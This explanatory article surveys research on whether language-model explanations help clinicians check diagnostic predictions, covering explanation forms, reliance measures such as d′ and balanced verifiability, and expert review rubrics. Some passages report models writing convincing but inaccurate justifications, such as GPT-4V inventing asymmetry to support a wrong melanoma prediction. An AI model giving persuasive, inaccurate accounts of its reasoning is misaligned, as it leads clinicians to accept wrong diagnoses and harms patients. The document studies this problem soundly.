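# Do AI-written explanations help people check a model's predictions? Evidence from diagnosis

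## What does it mean to check a prediction with an AI-written explanation?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient and name a likely disease. Physicians increasingly use them for this, partly because a model can also explain its choice in ordinary prose. The disease it names is its *prediction*, and the text that gives its reasons is an *explanation*. Models make mistakes, so someone has to decide whether to accept each prediction. Researchers in medicine and computer science have been studying whether explanations improve that decision or only make people more likely to accept the prediction.

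In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with severe pain in the upper abdomen that goes through to her back. A model given her record predicts acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, and gives four reasons. The pain is typical of the disease; she has vomited repeatedly; an ultrasound last year showed gallstones, which are a common cause; and her blood level of lipase, an enzyme that leaks from an inflamed pancreas, is 840 units per litre, fourteen times the upper limit of normal. The last reason is wrong, because the lipase in her record is 84, against an upper limit of 60. The record also shows that she has taken ibuprofen every day for two months for a bad knee, which none of the four reasons mentions.

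Clinicians can most easily check whether each stated fact is in the record. With the laboratory results open, this takes a minute and little medical knowledge, and it exposes the wrong lipase value. Judging whether the facts support the conclusion is harder. Clinicians usually want a lipase of at least three times the upper limit before they count it towards pancreatitis, so 840 would be strong evidence and 84 is weak, but only a reader who knows the threshold can see how much the correction weakens the argument. The clinician also has to consider whether another diagnosis fits better. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers, an ulcer can perforate the gut wall, and a perforation brings severe upper abdominal pain and sometimes a modest rise in lipase. The explanation doesn't point to this possibility, so the clinician has to think of it unaided and go back to the record to find the ibuprofen. One evaluator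 in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians judge models' clinical reasoning, described a similar gap, complaining that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests.

In the United States, this sort of checking helps determine whether medical device rules apply to a program that advises clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the conditions for falling outside those rules in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One is that the developer must intend the clinician to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, and so not to rely primarily on it. The FDA considers this condition unmet when software is for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Decisions about a suspected perforation arguably fall into this category.

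### Forms of explanation

A model can give different kinds of explanation depending on the prompt. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, real radiology cases with three prompts. One patient was a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for years and had a mass in that eye socket and others in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented layer of the eye. When the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, GPT-4 restated the findings in a few sentences and diagnosed metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye.

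A prompt to explain step by step produced a *chain-of-thought explanation*, which reasoned from the findings (long-standing blindness, a mass in the eye, and spread to the liver and bones) to a prediction of metastatic melanoma of the eye. A prompt to list and explain several diagnoses produced a *ranked differential diagnosis*, which gave five candidates in order of likelihood with a short reason for or against each. This list shows the reader alternatives, which a chain of thought may not do, but it includes only those the model generated. Melanoma was not among the five, so changing the form of the explanation can also change the prediction, which makes the forms harder to compare. Boj Friedrich Hoppe, a radiologist on the team, says in a statement from the Munich hospital LMU Klinikum (2026) that a plausible-sounding answer is not enough, and that physicians must be able to follow which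 findings support a diagnosis and where the uncertainties lie.

A *post-hoc explanation* is written after the prediction is final, sometimes by a different model. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to tell melanoma from harmless moles and had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write reasons for whatever the classifier predicted. In one case the classifier classified an irregular but benign mole as melanoma. To support this wrong prediction, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma.

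Newer reasoning models work through a problem in a long text, called the *reasoning trace*, before they answer, and users often see only a summary of it. A person who must accept or reject a prediction can use only the text they see. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) likewise evaluates the displayed justification and leaves out any hidden chain of thought. Whether the text describes what actually led the model to its prediction is a separate question, one of *faithfulness*.

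Developers of dermatology tools have mostly relied on pictures rather than written reasons, and Xu and colleagues tested the two most common kinds alongside written reasons. A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction, but the reader has to work out why they mattered. Similar-case retrieval puts earlier images next to the new one for comparison. In this experiment, the retrieved images all had the label that the classifier had predicted, so a reader checking a prediction of melanoma saw only melanomas, even though some harmless moles might have looked more like the new image. Written reasons, unlike both kinds of picture, consist of claims that a reader can check against the record one by one. However, they are also arguments for the prediction, and people may accept an argument without checking it.

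### Accepting, rejecting and trusting

*Verification*, in the sense that matters for the woman with abdominal pain, is a person's judgement of whether a particular prediction is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the word this way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly, for systematic protocols with which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such tests might establish that a model is right about pancreatitis nine times in ten, but not whether it is right about this patient.

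If the clinician accepts the prediction of pancreatitis but the patient has a perforated ulcer, that is *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong prediction. But a scan might still show pancreatitis, since lipase is not always high in people with the disease. In that case, a clinician who rejected the prediction because of the misquoted number would have shown *underreliance*, which means rejecting a correct prediction.

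Both terms depend on how a decision turned out, and Fok and Weld object to this. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to defer to the system when in doubt. Yet on the rare occasion when the system errs, that deference counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld would prefer to call reliance appropriate when people follow whichever party is more likely to be right. Their point is fair as a way to judge a person, but experimenters usually know the right answer beforehand and score against it, so the outcome-based terms fit most of the evidence.

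*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. According to the FDA, it can lead to two kinds of error. If a clinician starts treating pancreatitis because the model predicted it, but the patient has a perforated ulcer, that is an error of commission. If the clinician never orders the scan that would reveal the perforation, because nothing on the screen prompted it, that is an error of omission. Urgency makes the bias worse because the clinician has less time to consider anything else.

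*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust in predictions and how often those predictions are correct. If a model is right in 80% of similar cases, a clinician who feels about 80% sure of its predictions is well calibrated. But a clinician who feels 80% sure of every prediction is calibrated on average and still can't tell which ones to reject. The ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones is called *discrimination*. A person can score highly without it. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, someone who accepts every answer will judge 90% of them correctly without reading any explanation.

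### Two conditions for an explanation to help

An explanation helps readers tell correct predictions from wrong ones only if its reasoning is flawed more often when the prediction is wrong and readers can notice the flaws.

A hypothetical example shows why this kind of check works only if errors are more common in explanations for wrong predictions and the reader notices them. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a careful reader searches the explanations for misquoted laboratory values. If 10% of the explanations contain one, whether or not the prediction is right, the reader flags 10 predictions, of which 2 are wrong. That is 20%, the same error rate as for all 100 predictions, so the check doesn't help. Suppose instead that misquoted values appear in half of the explanations for wrong predictions and 5% of those for right ones. The reader then flags 14 predictions,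 of which 10 are wrong. Of the remaining 86, only 10 are wrong, or about 12%. If the reader overlooks half of the misquotations, about 16% of the unflagged predictions are wrong, and roughly half of the benefit is lost.

Fok and Weld describe two ways in which the quality of an explanation can fail to match the correctness of the prediction. First, a prediction may be wrong although the reasons for it are credible. Had the model left out the lipase in the pancreatitis case, its three remaining reasons would all be true, and the patient might still have a perforated ulcer. Second, the prediction may be right although the explanation is bad. Readers may then reject a correct answer, and those who don't still have to work out the case from scratch, as they would without the explanation. The eye cancer case is a mild real example. GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, but under the heading "Pathological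 Confirmation" it noted only that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. The case description contains no result from that tissue, so the diagnosis had not been confirmed.

Whether a reader notices a flaw depends on what they know. Someone with no medical training can understand the sentence about the two halves of the mole and look at the photograph, but may still not know how much asymmetry is too much.

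Fok and Weld's clearest example of an explanation that helps is a maze. The AI system answers that a way out exists and draws the path. Finding a path takes a long search, but anybody can follow a drawn one and see whether it runs through a wall. The check works in only one direction, because a bad path does not prove that no good one exists. They then change the question to which of three exits is nearest. A drawn path to one exit now helps very little, whereas the shortest paths to all three would settle the question. This part is conjecture, not an experimental result, but diagnosis looks much more like the puzzle with three exits. The clinician wants the disease that best accounts for the findings, and four reasons for pancreatitis, even if all are true, do not show that a perforated ulcer accounts for them less well. On this reasoning, a ranked differential diagnosis should help more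 than a chain of thought, which an experiment can test.

Some evidence supports the general theory. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 earlier results and found five in which people with AI explanations did better than either people or AI alone and the improvement seemed to come from the explanations. In all five, the explanation let people verify the answer. However, Fok and Weld classified the results themselves, and the five tasks were things like trivia questions, mazes and multiple-choice tests, where a correct answer is much easier to recognise than a correct diagnosis.

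### Quality, appeal and effect on decisions

Studies of explanations examine three things that are easy to confuse: whether the explanation is good, whether people like it, and whether it improves their decisions.

Experts can judge the quality of an explanation without anyone using it to make a decision. Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists score each explanation from one to five for correctness and for how far it could support a diagnosis. Their agreement was only fair or moderate, so even quality is not clear-cut. A reviewer would certainly mark down the pancreatitis explanation for the lipase, but two reviewers might disagree about the missing ibuprofen.

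Liking is measured by what people report about themselves and the system. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations. Confidence and trust can rise as easily for wrong predictions as for right ones. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions from language models, recommends evaluating persuasiveness and clinical correctness separately. It cites an earlier experiment in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

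To learn how explanations affect decisions, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports such a comparison with 76 dermatologists and 16 images of moles and melanomas. Explanations from a system built for the task raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles) by 2.8 percentage points.

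Even a gain like this doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone check the predictions. If clinicians alone are right 60% of the time and a model 80%, an explanation that persuades them to accept every prediction will raise their accuracy to 80%. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, therefore looked to earlier experiments in which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that accepting every prediction could not raise the score. In those experiments, people given explanations did no better than people given only the predictions, and the explanations appeared to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. An average over all cases can hide this, so an experimenter who wants to know whether explanations help people check predictions has to look separately at the cases where the prediction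 was wrong.

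## How can we tell whether an explanation informed or merely persuaded?

Suppose a factory operator reviews 100 predictions about why a machine failed, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. When she sees only the predictions, she accepts 60 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. When she also sees explanations, she accepts 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. In this way, explanations can raise a person's overall accuracy (here from 72% to 78%) while making her worse at catching errors.

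| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 72 | 78 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | 0.60 |

Without explanations, she makes 72 correct judgements, accepting 60 right predictions and rejecting 12 wrong ones. With explanations, she makes 78, accepting 72 right predictions but rejecting only 6 wrong ones. The total rises even though she catches half as many errors, because right predictions are four times as common as wrong ones and she now accepts more of both. If she had accepted all 100 predictions without reading anything, she would have made 80 correct judgements.

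Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging her accuracy on right predictions with her accuracy on wrong ones. Her score falls from (0.75 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.675 to (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60. Accepting every prediction would score 0.5.

Whether she is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the explanations, she rejects 12 fewer right predictions but accepts 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong prediction does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, she would do better without them. In the pancreatitis case, a missed perforation is surely more than twice as bad as an unnecessary scan.

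### What agreement, accuracy and trust miss

The operator's agreement with the model rises from 68 predictions to 86, but an explanation that let her check perfectly would also raise it, to 80. More agreement therefore doesn't show whether she was informed or persuaded. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI system, and thirteen measured overreliance separately. The reviewers had excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, so the wider literature probably separates these measures less often.

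A 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan shows how accuracy can improve without any new information. They asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI system was right 87% of the time. One group saw only the system's prediction, while another also saw a heat map that highlighted words at random. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the group with random highlighting ranked higher than the prediction-only group on both accuracy and acceptance of the predictions. Random highlighting can't help anyone recognise a fake review, so these people presumably deferred more often to the more accurate system.

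Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

Stated trust is only loosely related to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores correlated at 0.425 with following the AI system's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A fall in trust may therefore accompany the checking that an explanation should encourage.

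Ratings are more useful when researchers collect them for each case and compare them with the system's actual performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 predictions each about skin lesions. For each prediction, participants rated their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers then measured how far these ratings were from the system's performance on the cases each person saw. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so these lay participants barely distinguished trusting a prediction from thinking it accurate. Their calibration did not detectably improve over the 15 cases.

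The same comparison works for people's confidence in their own judgements. Suppose the operator is 74% sure on average without explanations and 90% sure with them. She is right 72% of the time without them and 78% with them, so her overconfidence grows from 2 percentage points to 12. With explanations, she is right about only 30% of the model's wrong predictions. If she is also 90% sure of those judgements, she is overconfident by 60 points in the cases that matter most.

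### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Signal detection theory describes decisions under uncertainty with two numbers, one for how well a person tells two kinds of case apart and another for how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. When a person checks a model's predictions, accepting a right one is a *hit* and accepting a wrong one is a *false alarm*.

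The theory assumes that each prediction gives the operator some impression of how sound it is. Right predictions seem sounder on average, but the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, so some wrong predictions seem sounder than some right ones. She accepts every prediction above a certain cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), and the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them is the *response criterion*, *c*:

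d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.75) is about 0.67. A d′ of 0 means the operator accepts right and wrong predictions equally often. A negative c means she leans towards accepting.

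Without explanations, her hit rate is 60/80 = 0.75 and her false-alarm rate is 8/20 = 0.40:

d′ = 0.674 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.93

c = −½ (0.674 − 0.253) ≈ −0.21

With explanations, the rates are 72/80 = 0.90 and 14/20 = 0.70:

d′ = 1.282 − 0.524 ≈ 0.76

c = −½ (1.282 + 0.524) ≈ −0.90

An informative explanation would have raised d′. Here d′ fell somewhat and c moved a long way towards acceptance, which is the pattern we would expect from persuasion. The change in c accounts for most of the fall in balanced accuracy, which would have dropped to about 0.62 even if d′ had stayed at 0.93. The fall in d′ is also much less certain than the change in c. With only 20 wrong predictions, the standard error of the difference in d′ is nearly 0.5, so a fall of 0.17 could easily be due to chance.

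A similar pattern appears in real data, though the judges were AI models rather than people. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct. When the answers came with chain-of-thought explanations, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 13.8 percentage points on average, but their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The criterion moved by 0.45 towards acceptance, and d′ did not clearly change. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall while rejecting fewer wrong answers.

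*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to people's judgments in four existing datasets with 16 kinds of explanation, including highlighted words and examples. It found no clear overall increase in d′. A lower criterion isn't necessarily a mistake when the AI system is more accurate than the person, but an instruction to accept more predictions could lower the criterion without any explanation.

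The measure d′ is infinite if someone accepts every right prediction or rejects every wrong one, which often happens when each participant sees only a few cases. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′ instead, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination.

### False trust depends on the model's accuracy

A hospital might want to know how many of the predictions its clinicians accept are wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this share *false trust*:

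false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The operator's false trust rises from 8/68, or 12%, to 14/86, or 16%. These figures depend on the model as well as on her. If p is the model's accuracy, H her hit rate and F her false-alarm rate, then

false trust = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

| Model's accuracy | False trust, prediction only | False trust, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
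| 50% | 35% | 44% |
| 80% | 12% | 16% |
| 95% | 3% | 4% |

In each column the operator behaves identically and only the model changes. With explanations, she accepts 70% of wrong predictions whether false trust is 44% or 4%. Comparing false trust between two experiments is therefore misleading unless the models were equally accurate. Palod and colleagues fixed accuracy at 50% in every condition, so their conditions can be compared with one another, but their false trust figures are much higher than a hospital with a good model would see.

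Even when accuracy is fixed, studies have to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers alongside false trust. Someone who accepts only the one prediction she is sure of and rejects the other 99 can have a false trust of zero. False trust can also fall while people accept more wrong answers, as it did in this experiment when people saw a one-sided explanation instead of the answer alone.

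### Balanced verifiability

Acceptance rates don't show which judgements the explanation changed. For this purpose, Zhu and colleagues compare a rater's judgement of an answer alone with a judgement of the same answer plus its justification. They divide the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. In each cell they calculate the share judged correctly with the justification. *Balanced verifiability*, or v_bal, is the average of the four shares:

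v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The letters describe the judgement without the justification: a false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that the rater accepted, a true negative (TN) a wrong answer that the rater rejected, and so on. The operator's totals don't determine the four cells, but this is one way to fill them:

| Prediction | Without explanation | Cases | Judged correctly with explanation | Share |
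|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (FP) | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Rejected (TN) | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Right | Rejected (FN) | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Right | Accepted (TP) | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |

Her v_bal is about 0.57. If each case had equal weight, the 60 right predictions she found easy would dominate the result. Giving each cell equal weight makes wrong predictions count as much as right ones, and cases the rater found hard count as much as easy ones, so a model can't get a high score just by being right most of the time.

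Zhu and colleagues describe a score of 0.5 as random-level verification. A rater who tosses a coin scores 0.5 on average. A rater who accepts every answer also averages 0.5, with 0 in two cells and 1 in the other two, as does one who ignores the justification and repeats every earlier judgement. A score of 1 means that the rater judges every answer correctly when given the justification.

A score above 0.5 is weaker evidence than it seems. The operator scores 0.57 even though her balanced accuracy and d′ both fell. This is because she now accepts 15 of the 20 right predictions she used to reject, and these 20 count as much as the 60 easy ones. A rater who judges each case afresh and is right 70% of the time in every cell will score 0.70 without seeing any justification. A fair test would compare v_bal with the score raters get when they judge the cases a second time without justifications.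 Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters, after a study with 19 undergraduates had shown moderate agreement between models and people.

### Comparing people's final answers with their first ones

If a clinician already suspects pancreatitis and the model predicts it, her acceptance doesn't show that she relied on the model. For this reason Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for their own answer before showing them any advice, and count only cases where the advice differs. They define two measures:

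relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Explanations can affect the two measures in opposite ways. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed out important features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

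The two measures should be read together. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People who saw only the AI system's prediction had a relative self-reliance of 72%, and the researchers concluded that they were good at recognising wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 30%. They switched to correct advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answers. In the group that saw highlighted words as explanations, these switching rates were 39% and 31%. This suggests that the explanations helped people slightly in telling correct advice from wrong, but the evidence is marginal because the increase in switches to correct advice had a p-value of 0.05.

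The two measures fit choices between two options better than they fit diagnosis. A clinician may first suspect a kidney stone, see a wrong prediction of pancreatitis, and then correctly diagnose a perforated ulcer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's first answer and the system's prediction are both wrong, because they regard a correct final answer in such cases as collaboration rather than reliance.

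Guo and colleagues also measure how much people lose by deferring too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by deferring in the wrong cases. Suppose the operator disagrees with the model about 20 faults, and the model is right about 12 of them and she is right about 8. She sides with the model 15 times and gets 13 final answers right. If those 15 had included all 12 faults the model was right about, she would have got 17 right. With perfect choices, she would have got all 20. She therefore loses 3 answers by siding with the model too often and 4 by siding with it in the wrong cases. Always siding with the model would give 12 right answers, so better choices could add at most 8, and Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 8.

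They applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis also found too much reliance, but nearly all of the loss in performance came from people following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. Making people more sceptical in general would therefore have helped very little.

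### Designs that isolate the effect of an explanation

These measures can isolate the effect of an explanation only if the experiment has a *prediction-only arm*, a group that sees the same predictions without explanations. Otherwise, an effect of the prediction may be attributed to the explanation. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations added nothing beyond the prediction. Cai and colleagues kept each answer fixed and varied only the accompanying text, so that the predictions were identical in every condition.

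In a *between-subject* design, each participant sees only one of the conditions. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions: the answer alone, or the answer with a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation supporting the answer, or arguments for and against it. The questions came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the participants were high school graduates who could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. With this design, people can't remember a case from another condition, but the groups may differ in ability and each group is smaller. Each person saw four wrong answers, giving about 100 judgements of them per condition, so a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two conditions could easily be chance.

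*Staged disclosure* shows which of a person's judgements changed and when. Participants give their own answer, then answer again after seeing the prediction. In a fuller version, they answer a third time after seeing the explanation separately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps. But committing to an answer may change what people do next. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time. Clinicians who see a prediction as soon as they open the record haven't committed to an answer, and may defer more to the model.

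*Planted errors* give researchers enough wrong predictions to study. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about five errors in 100 cases, so researchers select cases to include more errors. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI system with 86% accuracy but chose reviews so that half of its predictions were wrong. The rates at which people accept right and wrong predictions may carry over to ordinary use, but overall accuracy and false trust will not. Even the acceptance rates may be too optimistic if participants notice how often the system fails and become suspicious. Researchers can also invent errors, but a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot because whatever misled the model may also mislead the reader.

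A prediction-only arm can't show whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to its presence. Lai and Tan's random highlighting was a kind of placebo that helped test this. Cai and colleagues used a text version, giving the AI judges generic explanations that contained nothing about the question. These made the judges slightly less willing to accept answers, while specific and plausible explanations made them much more willing, so the judges were responding to the arguments and not merely to extra text.

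## What do experts find when they review a model's diagnostic reasoning?

In an *expert review*, specialists read what a model wrote about a case and score its reasoning, usually against a rubric. They don't have to accept or reject the model's prediction, so a review can't directly show whether explanations help people check predictions. But it can show whether the reasoning is flawed more often when the prediction is wrong. Specialists who have plenty of time and know the right answer have the best chance of noticing this.

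Expert reviewers have mostly judged models' reasoning favorably, rating some models' reasoning as highly as that of senior physicians, but they have also found correct diagnoses supported by poor reasoning. It is much less clear whether good reasoning is a sign of a correct diagnosis. In the study that seems to show the strongest link, the scorers already knew the correct diagnosis.

### How a review works

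The choice of cases largely determines how many errors there are for experts to find. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) used clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues. The patients are real, but the cases are heavily edited for teaching and disproportionately involve rare diseases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used 300 records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The researchers picked 139 more or less at random and the other 161 because the ward doctors and the models disagreed about the diagnosis. All ten models in the study scored lower on the second group.

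The organisers also decide what to hide from the reviewers. Buckley and colleagues hid whether a physician or an AI system had written each text. *Do I Trust the AI?* put the analyses of six models and several physicians into a uniform style, but displayed a reference diagnosis beside each one. A reference diagnosis makes mistakes easier to spot, but it can also cause hindsight bias, since an argument for pancreatitis looks worse to a reader who knows that the patient had a perforated ulcer.

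Reviewers should also be independent of the system they review, but often they are not. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents alter the findings in a case to see how the diagnosis changes. Two physicians who co-wrote the paper judged that the system's reasoning had fewer factual errors and better logic than ordinary chain-of-thought explanations.

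When several people score the same text, researchers measure how well they agree. Raw agreement can mislead because most explanations get good marks. Suppose two physicians each call 90 of 100 explanations sound, and they give the same verdict on 88. That sounds like close agreement, but if each had handed out the verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

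κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted κ, which counts close scores as partial agreement.

Specialists often disagree about how good a model's reasoning is. Bassett and colleagues had a second panel of specialists rescore 30 of the models' outputs, and its agreement with the first panel (weighted κ) was 0.41 for the diagnosis and 0.31 for the reasoning. The second panel did not have the patients' records, which may account for some of the disagreement. But the three dermatologists who scored explanations for Xu and colleagues also reached only fair or moderate agreement.

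Physicians seem to agree more about which analysis is better overall than about its specific strengths. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, 37 physicians ranked nine analyses of each case and scored them on seven dimensions, such as diagnostic accuracy and sound reasoning. The researchers measured agreement with *Kendall's W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 across the nine cases for the overall rankings, but fell below 0.3 in three cases for the scores on separate dimensions. Physicians reviewing a case in their own specialty gave slightly lower scores than other physicians on every dimension, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

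### What the rubrics reward

Medical educators developed the *Revised-IDEA* rubric to score the reasoning in trainees' notes. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) adapted it for language models. It has four items worth ten points in total, and they count six or more as high-quality reasoning. The last column of the table shows how a reviewer might score the invented explanation for pancreatitis, which cited typical pain, vomiting, gallstones and a misquoted lipase result.

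| Item | Points | What earns them | Pancreatitis explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | Drawing the patient's data together into a coherent account | 3 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | A suitable range of possible diagnoses, in order of priority | 0 |
| Explanation | 0–2 | Linking the findings to the diagnosis through how the disease works | 2 |
| Alternatives | 0–2 | Weighing competing diagnoses and the evidence against the favoured one | 0 |

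The total of 5 falls just short of the threshold. If the model had added that a heart attack and a gallstone attack without pancreatitis were possible but less likely, and given a reason for each, it might have scored 9. The explanation would still have the wrong lipase, and it would not point to the ibuprofen or the ulcer. A reviewer who opened the record could deduct points for the lipase, but no item is specifically about whether the facts are true, and none is about whether the diagnosis is right. An explanation can also reach the threshold without mentioning any alternative if it gets full marks for the summary and the explanation.

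Reviewers can also compare texts instead of scoring them. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman and colleagues (2025) propose a framework in which practising doctors see unlabelled outputs from two models in random order and choose between them on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. People usually find it easier to choose than to score, and hiding the models' names guards against bias towards a famous one. But a doctor can prefer one of two explanations even when both support the wrong disease. Kocaman and colleagues tried the framework on summarising notes, extracting information and answering research questions, but not on diagnosis.

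Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, measure something else, which they call *expert alignment*: how far an explanation relies on the features that specialists consider important for the task. Specialists agree on a list of criteria once, and a model then scores any number of explanations against it. For predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one criterion is an age over 65. The scoring has several steps:

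1. A model (GPT-5-mini) splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact.
2. It sets aside claims that the patient's data don't support or that don't help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to.
4. It gives each group 1 if it fully reflects the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. A claim takes the score of its best group, and claims without a group get 0.
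5. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

If the criteria for pancreatitis were typical pain, gallstones and a lipase of at least three times the upper limit, the invented explanation would score 0.5. The claims about pain and gallstones would get 1 each. The vomiting claim would get 0 because it matches no criterion, and the lipase claim would get 0 because the record contradicts it. Unlike Revised-IDEA, this method directly penalizes the false lipase value. But the average covers only the claims the explanation makes, so leaving out the ibuprofen doesn't lower the score. An explanation that gave only the pain and the gallstones would score 1, even though it would be a weak argument for pancreatitis.

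### When another model does the scoring

Specialists are expensive, so many studies that report reasoning quality rely mainly on models to score it. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, score 1,008 reasoning traces, and one author checked 50 of the results. Havaldar and colleagues had doctoral students in machine learning, trained by specialists, check the scoring of 35 explanations. The specialists themselves looked at 10 to 20 claims for each task.

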